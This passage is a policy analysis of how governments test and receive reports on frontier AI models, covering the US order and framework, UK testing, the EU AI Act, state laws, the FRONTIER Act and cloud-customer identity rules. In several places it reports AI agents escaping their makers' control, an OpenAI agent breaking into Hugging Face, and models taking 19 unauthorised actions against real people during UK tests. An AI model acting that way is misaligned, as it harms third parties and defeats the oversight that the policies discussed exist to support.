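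Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still meet the terms. The period also ends when the first partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If partners had received Claude Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, 7 April, the government could have had access from 8 March. By then, Anthropic's staff had been using an early version for twelve days. The period never starts for a model that a company does not plan to release, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

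Section 3 does not mention the developer's own red-team results. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face more probing questions about those results, their training data and their model design. Without that information, government testers could spend much of a 30-day window rediscovering what the company already knows. The Service also warns that the voluntary arrangement could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

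The last clause, (c), states that nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This protects companies less than it seems to, because it applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws. Commerce therefore did not contradict the order when it used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models ten days later. Section 5 also states that the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a company that felt compelled to wait for permission could not sue based on clause (c).

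### Choosing the trusted partners

Under clause (b)(iii), developers can work with the government to choose the trusted partners. The purpose is to let banks, utilities and other operators of critical infrastructure start repairs early. The White House published no criteria for choosing partners, and the Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

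Before the order, companies chose who got access to their models, within limits. Anthropic ran a programme called Project Glasswing for access to Mythos, and OpenAI had a similar one called Daybreak. Claims Journal reported in early May that the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access to Mythos.

By July, according to CNBC, both companies needed government approval for their partner lists. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) traced the claim to CNBC's two unnamed sources and linked the change to a government programme called Gold Eagle. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary. Both accounts can be true if companies may leave the programme but need approval to add partners while they remain in it. Even so, requiring approval is stronger than "collaborate", the word used in the order.

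Foreign organisations have the most reason to worry about the choice. Anthropic had planned to extend Mythos to 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Chatham House recounts that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos after weeks of negotiations, but the export restriction removed that access days later, in June. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that in August it was still unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner.

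### The framework of August 2026

The administration has confirmed very little about the framework it wrote to carry out section 3. A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was "complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official also said the administration was talking to "many more" companies besides Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which had commented on a draft.

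Most other details come from unnamed people briefed on meetings at the White House on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the text is secret and that attendees could not scan or photograph it, so sources were partly relying on memory. Another Axios *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the meetings, gave the fullest description of the framework's contents.

| | Published order | Framework, according to unnamed sources |
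|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Cyber capabilities above a classified threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
| Open models | No exclusion | Excluded |
| State of the model | Not specified | As close to public release as possible |
| Review | NSA director decides on coverage; no agency named to test the model | Officials from several agencies |
| Security | "Appropriate" safeguards | High-security storage and detailed access logs |

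According to the sources, the definition is vague, with no clear meaning for either "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One told Axios that the government was in effect assuming companies would know when they were making a frontier model. That may be true of OpenAI, but a smaller company whose model is excellent at hacking and ordinary at everything else would find it harder to tell. The framework may rely on the NSA's classified threshold to settle such cases, but none of the accounts explains how that threshold fits with the definition.

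Leaving out open models is a more serious gap. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, so anyone can download the model, remove its safeguards and keep a copy that the developer cannot recall. Testing before release therefore matters more for open models than for closed ones, which a company can restrict or repair after launch. The exclusion is practical for the many leading open models from Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, that would hardly volunteer them to the NSA, but this does not explain why American open models should be exempt. According to Nolan, some companies that work with open models were unsure whether they were allowed to submit one, and some feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

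The request for nearly finished models also has a drawback. These models behave much like the released version, whereas test results from an early snapshot can be out of date by launch. But by then the company has set a launch date and has little time to correct a serious fault. User trials were another issue with the draft. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarised a Politico report that the companies asked to continue A/B testing, in which different users get different versions of a model, without government interference, and that the White House accepted. If those trials include covered models, some customers could be using a version before the government has finished examining it.

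Axios wrote that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, which could refer to company or government employees. Nolan took this to suggest that a company would have to restrict its own staff's use of an unreleased model, a large concession from companies that use such models for daily work. But the term may apply only to government employees. The order requires protection against insider risk when the government has access, and detailed logs of who opens the model would serve that purpose. The framework's text is not yet public, so it is too early to treat it as a limit on companies' internal use.

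### The September pact and the October task force

In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, President Trump asked leading AI companies to join a voluntary safety pact. He described their part as "tremendous self-policing", according to the Associated Press story in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. The pact therefore provides even weaker oversight than the CAISI agreements, which at least let the government test models.

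Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Five days later, the task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Officials would learn from these reports what a model, or someone using it, had already done, and could check whether government tests had missed something.

The announcement also addressed a gap that Axios had identified a month earlier. The August framework had no process for companies to report real incidents publicly, even though an OpenAI agent had recently broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But a mandatory demand needs a legal basis, and Congress had not passed a law defining an incident or specifying who should investigate one. Reuters mentioned no legal authority, deadline or penalty for the new demand. Unless the administration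 can point to an existing law, a company that ignored the demand would probably risk only official displeasure.

### Whether this is licensing in practice

Official displeasure may be enough to make voluntary testing compulsory in practice. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare in October, calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system". Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, made the full argument in August in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The main evidence is what happened to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 after Commerce restricted Anthropic's models on 12 June.

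After the White House had seen what GPT-5.6 could do, two of its offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

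OpenAI complied with the request, opening a limited preview on 26 June, and said it had shared the participants' names with the government. Altman publicly called the restriction "bad news" and had told staff it was not the company's preferred long-term approach. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch, which the request had delayed by at least twelve days.

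Conner argues that although no single step amounts to licensing, together they do, because officials now set the standard, influence who gets early access and approve the release date. Conner also sees the restriction on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. On the right, Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, whom Nolan quotes, also described a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy.

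The case for a voluntary route predates these events. Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires*, published in Lawfare on 5 May, that the president probably could not force companies to submit models for vetting. They looked at the Defense Production Act, an emergency economic powers law and the Communications Act of 1934, and found none a good fit. The Defense Production Act lets officials collect information from industry, but they thought compelling a company to hand over a model goes well beyond that.

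One proposal was for companies to let CAISI test models with significant new capabilities two or three weeks before launch. If the tests showed a threat to important systems, CAISI would tell CISA. If CISA's director then judged that a significant incident was likely to occur imminently, the director could use an existing emergency fund to help local governments and businesses check their networks and prepare. Companies would cooperate because none would want to have skipped a test before a wave of cyberattacks, and because a working voluntary system would weaken the case for a compulsory one.

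Ball and Frazier were right that companies would take part, but companies also have motives that the two did not describe. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a source who said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Ball and Frazier's list of possible legal powers also omitted export controls, which Commerce used against Anthropic less than six weeks later. Companies find it harder to refuse a request from an agency that can cut off a product's foreign users.

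The White House also departed from what they had recommended. They wanted a civilian centre to run the tests using objective, publicly disclosed evaluations and to share the results with the people who defend networks. The order did create a clearinghouse for software flaws, which serves the last aim, but it put a classified benchmark and the NSA at the centre. The events of the summer therefore count against secret and open-ended reviews more than against voluntary testing itself.

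A licence normally requires permission to act and carries a penalty for acting without it. The GPT-5.6 case nearly meets the first condition, since Lutnick wanted approval and OpenAI waited for it. The evidence of a penalty is weaker. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. If Commerce acted because of what the models could do, other companies had less reason to see the action as punishment for disobedience. Both episodes predate the August framework, so they cannot show how officials have applied it.

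"Licensing in practice" is therefore a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6, but it is unproven for the system as a whole. In one respect, a real licensing law would be better for the companies, because it would normally include published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. OpenAI had none of these in June. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, criticised the framework on similar grounds in August, writing, according to TechCentral.ie, that the country still lacked a "statutory, predictable process" for evaluating frontier models. Conner's proposal would meet much of this objection by having Congress let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review.

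### British access and the request to test first

The UK AISI also depends on developers' cooperation, because it has no legal power to make an American company hand over a model. Companies have still given it substantial access. Nolan reported that in July 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and without important cyber classifiers, the filters that screen for hacking. During those tests the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, so a model with fewer safeguards can be dangerous even when a government is testing it.

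American officials and scholars have benefited from this work. British tests supported Anthropic's findings about the first Mythos model when some people dismissed the company's warnings as publicity, and Ball and Frazier relied on those tests in their argument. A second government that runs its own tests can catch mistakes by the developer and CAISI.

In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until a US review, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Most of the coverage, including the Reuters article, relies on a single Politico story of 24 September, which cited one person familiar with the matter and one senior American official. The White House and the two companies did not immediately reply to Reuters' requests for comment. Two sources are a narrow basis,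 but one was a US official, which makes the story more credible than an outsider's complaint would be.

The White House reportedly wanted American systems to be secure before companies shared the models with partners. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, also quoted a blunter explanation, "Because they're American companies". The security argument has some force, since a model that can break into American government networks is a risk wherever a copy or an account exists. But it justifies a short head start much better than a long one, and an attack is unlikely to begin at a close ally's testing institute.

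Reports differ on what the White House requested. Politico reported that the British had to wait for the American review, so they could still have tested a model before launch if the Americans finished early. According to The Telegraph, the request was not to share new models with the UK AISI before release, so the institute could have started testing only when customers got the model. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed its position. Neither the administration nor the companies immediately answered Reuters' questions about the reversal, according to The Straits Times, so the public evidence for both the request and its withdrawal consists of newspaper reports.

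The institute has also missed at least one important model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it access beforehand, according to a Financial Times report described in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic had not confirmed its reasons when ITPro published *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, so it is unclear whether the American request was the cause. British officials reportedly feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called any British AI strategy that relied on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious". That forecast may prove too gloomy, given the reported reversal in October, but British ministers have no legal means to secure access while every frontier model they want to test belongs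 to a company abroad.

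## Reporting duties in statutes and bills

A developer can legally refuse requests from CAISI or the UK AISI, but the European Union, California and, from January 2027, New York require some reports. South Korea and China also have compulsory systems, and a bill in Congress would replace much of the state law with federal duties. The regimes differ mainly in how early officials learn about a dangerous model and what they can then do about it.

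### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kodama and Chen describe stricter requirements for "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Every covered developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

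SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. A developer must report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if someone dies or is injured. It must also report harm caused by a catastrophic risk, and any case in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in the summer injured nobody, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report the break-in to California unless the agent also deceived the company's monitors.

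Large developers send the office summaries of the risks from internal use every three months or on "another reasonable schedule specified by the large frontier developer", so a company can choose a longer interval if it can defend it as reasonable. SB 53 gives the office no power to demand the tests behind these summaries. Even so, this is the only duty now in force in the United States to tell a government about models the public may never see, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

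California requires large developers to publish a report on their websites, at or before a model's release, that summarises their risk assessments and the results. Companies do not have to send the state their red-team results for a model they are about to release. State officials can read the published report when everyone else does.

The SB 53 clause that sets million-dollar fines, as Kodama and Chen quote it, covers only large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report incidents, but it faces no fine under that clause if it fails to do so.

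New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it now closely follows SB 53. It requires more detailed safety frameworks than SB 53 and sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, compared with SB 53's 15 days. According to Hochul's announcement, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

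Neither state requires companies to hire outside evaluators. According to CSIS, legislators included this requirement in drafts of both laws but later removed it, so developers must disclose only whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois kept the requirement in its SB 315.

### The European Union's Model Report

The EU's AI Act covers more models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious, large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* lists this threshold as under review.

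Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the notice can arrive months before the model is finished. Officials learn from it that a model is coming, but almost nothing about what the model will be able to do.

The EU AI Act requires developers to test their models, reduce the risks and keep technical documentation, which the European Commission can request. The Code of Practice, which companies can use to show that they comply, adds a Model Report containing the test results. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Signatories must give the report to the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, by the time they put the model on the European market.

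The company explains in the report why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, how it tested the model and what outside evaluators found. Along with the scores, it must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the European AI Office can ask for more. Random selection stops a company from sending only its most flattering examples, although five samples from a test with thousands of questions will usually miss a rare failure.

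The Code also sets standards for the tests. According to Kodama and Chen, these include giving evaluators access to model versions with minimal safeguards, where these exist and security allows, and a recommended 20 business days before release. Independent external evaluators should examine each new model unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one.

The AI Office does not have to approve the report before launch. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full version up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim one. Companies that refuse to sign the Code, such as Meta, must show in another way that they comply with the Act. The Commission warns them in its guidelines to expect more requests for information and for access to their models, which gives companies a practical reason to sign.

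Deadlines for incident reports depend on the harm. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Theft of model weights counts as a security breach even if nobody is hurt.

### How Brussels has used its powers since August

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether a company complies, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. It can require access to the model through a programming interface, or to the source code. It can then order the company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw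 or recall the model.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a developer with €30 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is €900 million.

The Commission used Article 91 within weeks. The first letters date from 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them.

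Most of these letters had little to do with dangerous capabilities. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked the 30 or more companies about copyright, and asked only some developers of the most advanced models about security. The security questions covered protection against model theft by people or AI, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring of use after release. A company that ignores such a letter risks a fine for not answering only if the Commission sends a second demand.

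The Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by AI systems that had escaped control, as dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). OpenAI had already notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the Act, according to Euractiv. But the AI Office judged that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

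In November the Commission asked for further information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials were assessing the replies by 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month.

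Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely reason is that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and the OpenAI agent had escaped from a test. If the Act does not cover such incidents, the EU's powers will be weakest before release, when an early warning would be most useful.

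The Commission does not appear to have used Article 92 yet. An open letter from civil society groups, which Uuk summarised in late November, still urged it to move from information requests to evaluations and, if necessary, to fines and removal from the market. The AI Office has few staff for that work. Forty of them work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, and they have to cover every developer above the threshold. The European Commission's *Call for participants* also invited outside experts to an AI Office workshop on evaluating systemic-risk models.

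On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier nevertheless said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would be easier to defend in court if the Commission had first tested the model.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Under Article 32, a developer whose system exceeds a compute threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local agent, who handles the submission.

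If a company does not comply, the ministry can order it to correct the problem, and a company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The fine is too small to give a frontier developer much reason to comply, though one might do so to stay on good terms with Korean officials and customers.

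China's rules are much older and serve a different purpose. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, regardless of model size. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. It submits its own assessment and supporting material to the provincial office, whose staff can test the model before the file goes to the national regulator. The filing works as a licence because the service cannot properly launch until this process ends.

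Under Chinese technical standards, a provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable. It also needs a separate bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those sampled. The 31 risks mostly concern political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and personal rights, so a model could pass these tests and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. The measures exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public.

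China therefore has the strongest control over launches, but it gathers little of the information that Western governments want about frontier models.

### One release in California and the EU

Suppose a Californian company has $2 billion in annual revenue, has signed the EU Code, and plans to train a model using 3 × 10^26 operations. It starts training on 1 October 2026, lets staff use the model from 4 January 2027, and launches it in California and the EU on 1 March. On 12 April it discovers that an intruder has copied the weights. Nobody is hurt, and the company closes the case on 1 June.

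| Date | To the EU AI Office | To California's Office of Emergency Services |
|---|---|---|
| By 15 October 2026 | Notice that the model will pass 10^25 operations | Nothing |
| About 31 March 2027 | Nothing | Summary of any risk assessment of internal use, if the company reports by calendar quarter |
| 1 March 2027 | Model Report, or an interim version | Nothing; the company publishes a report on its website |
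| By 22 March 2027 | Full Model Report, if the company sent an interim one | Nothing |
| By 17 April 2027 | First report of the theft | Nothing, because nobody was hurt |
| By 15 May 2027 | Progress report, four weeks later | Nothing |
| By 31 July 2027 | Final report, within 60 days of closing the case | Nothing |

The EU is told about the model four and a half months before launch, while California's emergency office first hears from the company a month after launch. By then, the company's staff have used the model for almost three months. If a company reported its internal assessments sooner, California could receive some information before the EU, which has no equivalent routine summary of internal use.

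The theft matters most, but the state where the company is based has no right to a report until someone is injured. The AI Office gets one within five days and can then make an Article 91 request or conduct an Article 92 evaluation. The company does not have to give either government any test results before launch day. If the Model Report contained an alarming score on 1 March, customers would already be using the model when officials read it.

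### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which US Representative Jay Obernolte drafted in July, would create a federal version of these duties. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

The bill defines a frontier model by training compute. The July text gives the threshold as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations, but the drafters clearly meant 10^26. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a developer could not stay below the threshold by splitting its training into several runs, a loophole that the 2024 Commerce proposal left open.

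Every frontier developer would publish a report when it launches a model and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer, defined as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also send the Under Secretary a summary of risks from internal use every three months. It could use another schedule only with the Under Secretary's agreement, whereas in California the company sets the schedule. Large developers would also have to pay for an annual audit and register their owners.

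The incident definition is also much wider than California's. Theft of weights or loss of control would count even without an injury, so the company in the example above would have had to report the theft within three days.

Another clause covers releases like that of Claude Mythos Preview. A company that gives a model confidentially to selected customers for security reasons can delay publishing its report, but it must send the report to the Under Secretary no later than the release.

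"Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation". The verifier would get unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate. At least every six months, it would send a report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company could not negotiate over a draft that officials had not seen. The company would have 14 days to describe its corrections, and the verifier would have another seven to judge them. The Under Secretary would receive the company's response by day 30. Officials could also demand the evidence behind the report, so they would see far more than summaries, but the reporting schedule would not be tied to launches.

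The Secretary of Commerce could act on this information. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days. The company could request a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would last 90 days and be renewable. A court could review the matter only after the final order, except on constitutional grounds. The penalty for violating an order could be $10 million per violation per day, and a person who wilfully violated one could face ten years in prison.

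This would be the only lawful way for the federal government to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June 2026, officials who wanted to delay GPT-5.6 on that ground would have needed an order with written reasons. But the limit would apply only when that was the stated ground, so an administration that cited theft by foreign rivals, or hacking short of a catastrophe, could argue that its other powers remained available.

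The bill would also stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports on catastrophic risk. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover these subjects. The word "new" could mean that existing duties would survive, but the drafters probably meant to replace them, because the bill lets state attorneys general receive the federal reports and sue over violations.

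The bill's timing is a defect because the ban on state rules would apply as soon as the bill became law, but the federal requirements would start later. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the federal channel for incident reports, and companies would have at least a year to publish their safety frameworks. For up to six months, a developer might have no working office to report an incident to. Congress could fix this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins.

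Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a bill on 24 September that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. The bill would also allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

| Regime | Covered developers | What the government receives | When | Recipient | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
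| California, SB 53 | From 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Incident reports; summaries on internal use | 15 days; three months or company's schedule | Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California | Incident reports | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
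| EU AI Act and Code | Above 10^25 operations | Notice; Model Report; incident reports; documents on request | Two weeks; by launch; 2 to 15 days | AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; recall |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | From 10^26 operations | Results of risk management | On the ministry's terms | Ministry of Science and ICT | Up to 30 million won |
| China, Interim Measures | Public services that can influence opinion | Security assessment and algorithm filing | Around launch, with approval first in practice | Cyberspace Administration | Blocked or suspended service |
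| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Incident reports; internal-use summaries; verifiers' reports | 72 hours; three months; six months | Under Secretary of Commerce | Up to $1 million per violation per day; suspension |

### OpenAI's framework and an evaluator without a veto

OpenAI's proposal of 2 June 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would make a company wait for a government test, which none of the Western laws does. Khan (2026) reviews the proposal provision by provision in a commentary of the same title for the Institute for Security and Technology.

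OpenAI wants Congress to turn the common parts of the state laws into a federal law, override state rules on the same risks, and make CAISI permanent. Once CAISI had enough expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a launch. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, for example because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also proposes regular outside assessments, which would cover progress in using AI to do AI research.

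Khan objects that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to test their models, and the deadline rule supports this. If five developers each released a qualifying model every two months, CAISI would need to complete 30 evaluations a year, or 2.5 a month, compared with about two a month up to May 2026. If each evaluation occupied one team for four weeks, a team could complete 13 a year, and three teams would be enough on average. But if all five companies planned a launch in the same month and the deadline were four weeks, three teams would finish only three evaluations, and two models would be released untested. This would probably happen, because companies often release models close together to match their rivals.

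More staff alone would not enable CAISI to stop a release. Even if CAISI had fifty teams and finished every evaluation on time, a company could still release a model that CAISI had found helps amateurs make a pathogen. The company would face bad publicity and possibly lawsuits, but Khan points out that liability after a catastrophe does not undo the harm.

Even with a veto, an agency would still depend on its staff. If it had too few testers, it would have to delay safe models or approve models it had barely examined. The EU shows that a formal power achieves little by itself. The Commission can recall a model, which is a much stronger power than OpenAI would give CAISI, but it seems not to have completed any Article 92 evaluations in its first four months with that power.

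An evaluator without a veto can still have influence beyond its own resources, so Khan's objection is too strong if it denies this. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, although no law required it to. A CAISI finding could have similar influence if another official could act on it, as the Secretary of Commerce could under the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI's framework includes no such official, so the objection holds against the framework as written.

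Khan suggests matching CAISI's budget to the number of evaluations, or replacing automatic release with a limited extension when CAISI misses a deadline. The extension seems the better minimum because it would stop models from being released untested when the agency is overloaded, without making companies wait indefinitely. Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic went further and proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

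## Records of who rents computing power

If a developer trains a model on rented computing power without telling any government, its cloud provider's records may be the only outside evidence of the training run.

### What a cloud bill can reveal

Cloud providers charge for AI chips by the hour, so they can turn a customer's bill into an estimate of training compute. An Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes

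10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

That is roughly 32,000 chips for 90 days, which would cost about $140 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out that customers usually have to reserve scarce chips in advance and negotiate orders of this size with a sales team. The provider therefore often knows about a large run before it starts.

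Payment details may point to a backer the customer has not mentioned, and login addresses suggest where its engineers work. An order for thousands of chips joined by a very fast network suggests training, because the chips have to exchange results constantly during training. Steady use also suggests training, because a training run tends to keep all its chips busy for weeks, while demand for a chatbot rises and falls with its users' day.

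These clues can mislead. Egan and Heim acknowledge that running a finished model for many users also takes a lot of computing power, and that providers cannot always tell this from training. Reinforcement learning makes the two even harder to distinguish, because the model improves by generating and grading huge numbers of its own answers. Egan and Heim also estimate that experiments bring a project's total compute to two to four times that of the final run, so a customer billed for 2 × 10^26 operations may have used only 5 × 10^25 to train the final model.

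A provider could settle the question by looking at what its customer is running, but confidentiality terms normally forbid this, and some providers sell "confidential computing" that makes it technically impossible. Egan and Heim would rely on chip-hours and the layout of the cluster, and have the provider question the customer when either looks unusual. That should identify most very large runs on a single provider's machines.

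### The proposed rule of January 2024

The US government's main attempt to use these records was *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule that BIS proposed on 29 January. It combined two presidential orders with different aims. On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump told Commerce to propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving to new ones before investigators could catch up. President Biden's 2023 order added duties concerning foreign resellers and AI training. The rule's legal basis was a law on economic emergencies, not the Defense Production Act.

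The rule was very broad because it began as a measure against hackers. It covered any American company that offers basic computing resources on which customers can run their own software, even as a free trial. A student in Brazil renting a small server for a hobby website would have had to pass an identity check, as would a company renting 32,000 chips.

Each provider would have needed a written customer identification programme, starting with a check on whether each customer and its beneficial owners were American. A beneficial owner is an individual who has substantial control over a customer or owns at least 25% of it. If the customer and all its beneficial owners were American, the provider would have had nothing more to do. BIS defined Americans as broadly here as in its later proposal for developers.

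For foreign customers and owners, the provider had to collect names, addresses, contact details and means of payment before opening an account. It also had to record the internet address, date and time of each login, and where the customer would use the service. It then had to check documents or other evidence until it could form a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. BIS left out national identity numbers because it thought verifying them would be unduly burdensome. Providers had to keep the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

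Most of this information would have stayed with the provider. Each year, the provider would have sent BIS a certificate giving the number of customers, a list of foreign resellers, details of foreign accounts whose holders it could not identify, and a description of its tools for detecting large training runs. BIS would not have had a searchable register of cloud customers, so investigators would still have had to ask the provider for an ordinary customer's name.

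An American provider could sell through a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran its own identification programme. If BIS demanded a copy, the provider had to supply it within ten days. A provider that received evidence of a reseller's failures had to act on it, and if it knew the reseller had not fixed them, it had 30 days to end the relationship.

A separate part of the rule required a provider to tell BIS about any transaction by or for a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model with potential uses in malicious hacking. The provider had to report within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. A foreign reseller had 15 days to tell its American provider, which had to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. BIS defined knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not protect itself by avoiding the facts.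 In one of BIS's examples, an American company would have had to report an investment in a foreign company, made partly in computing credits, because it had reason to believe that the foreign company would use the credits to train such a model.

The report had to give the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates and the type of chip. It also had to describe how the customer protected its model weights and any unauthorised access to them in the previous four years. A cloud provider would not normally know these security details and would have had to ask the customer.

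This timetable would have given BIS earlier warning than the quarterly notices it later proposed for developers. If a foreign company signed a contract on 1 March for training that began on 1 May, BIS would have had the report by 16 March.

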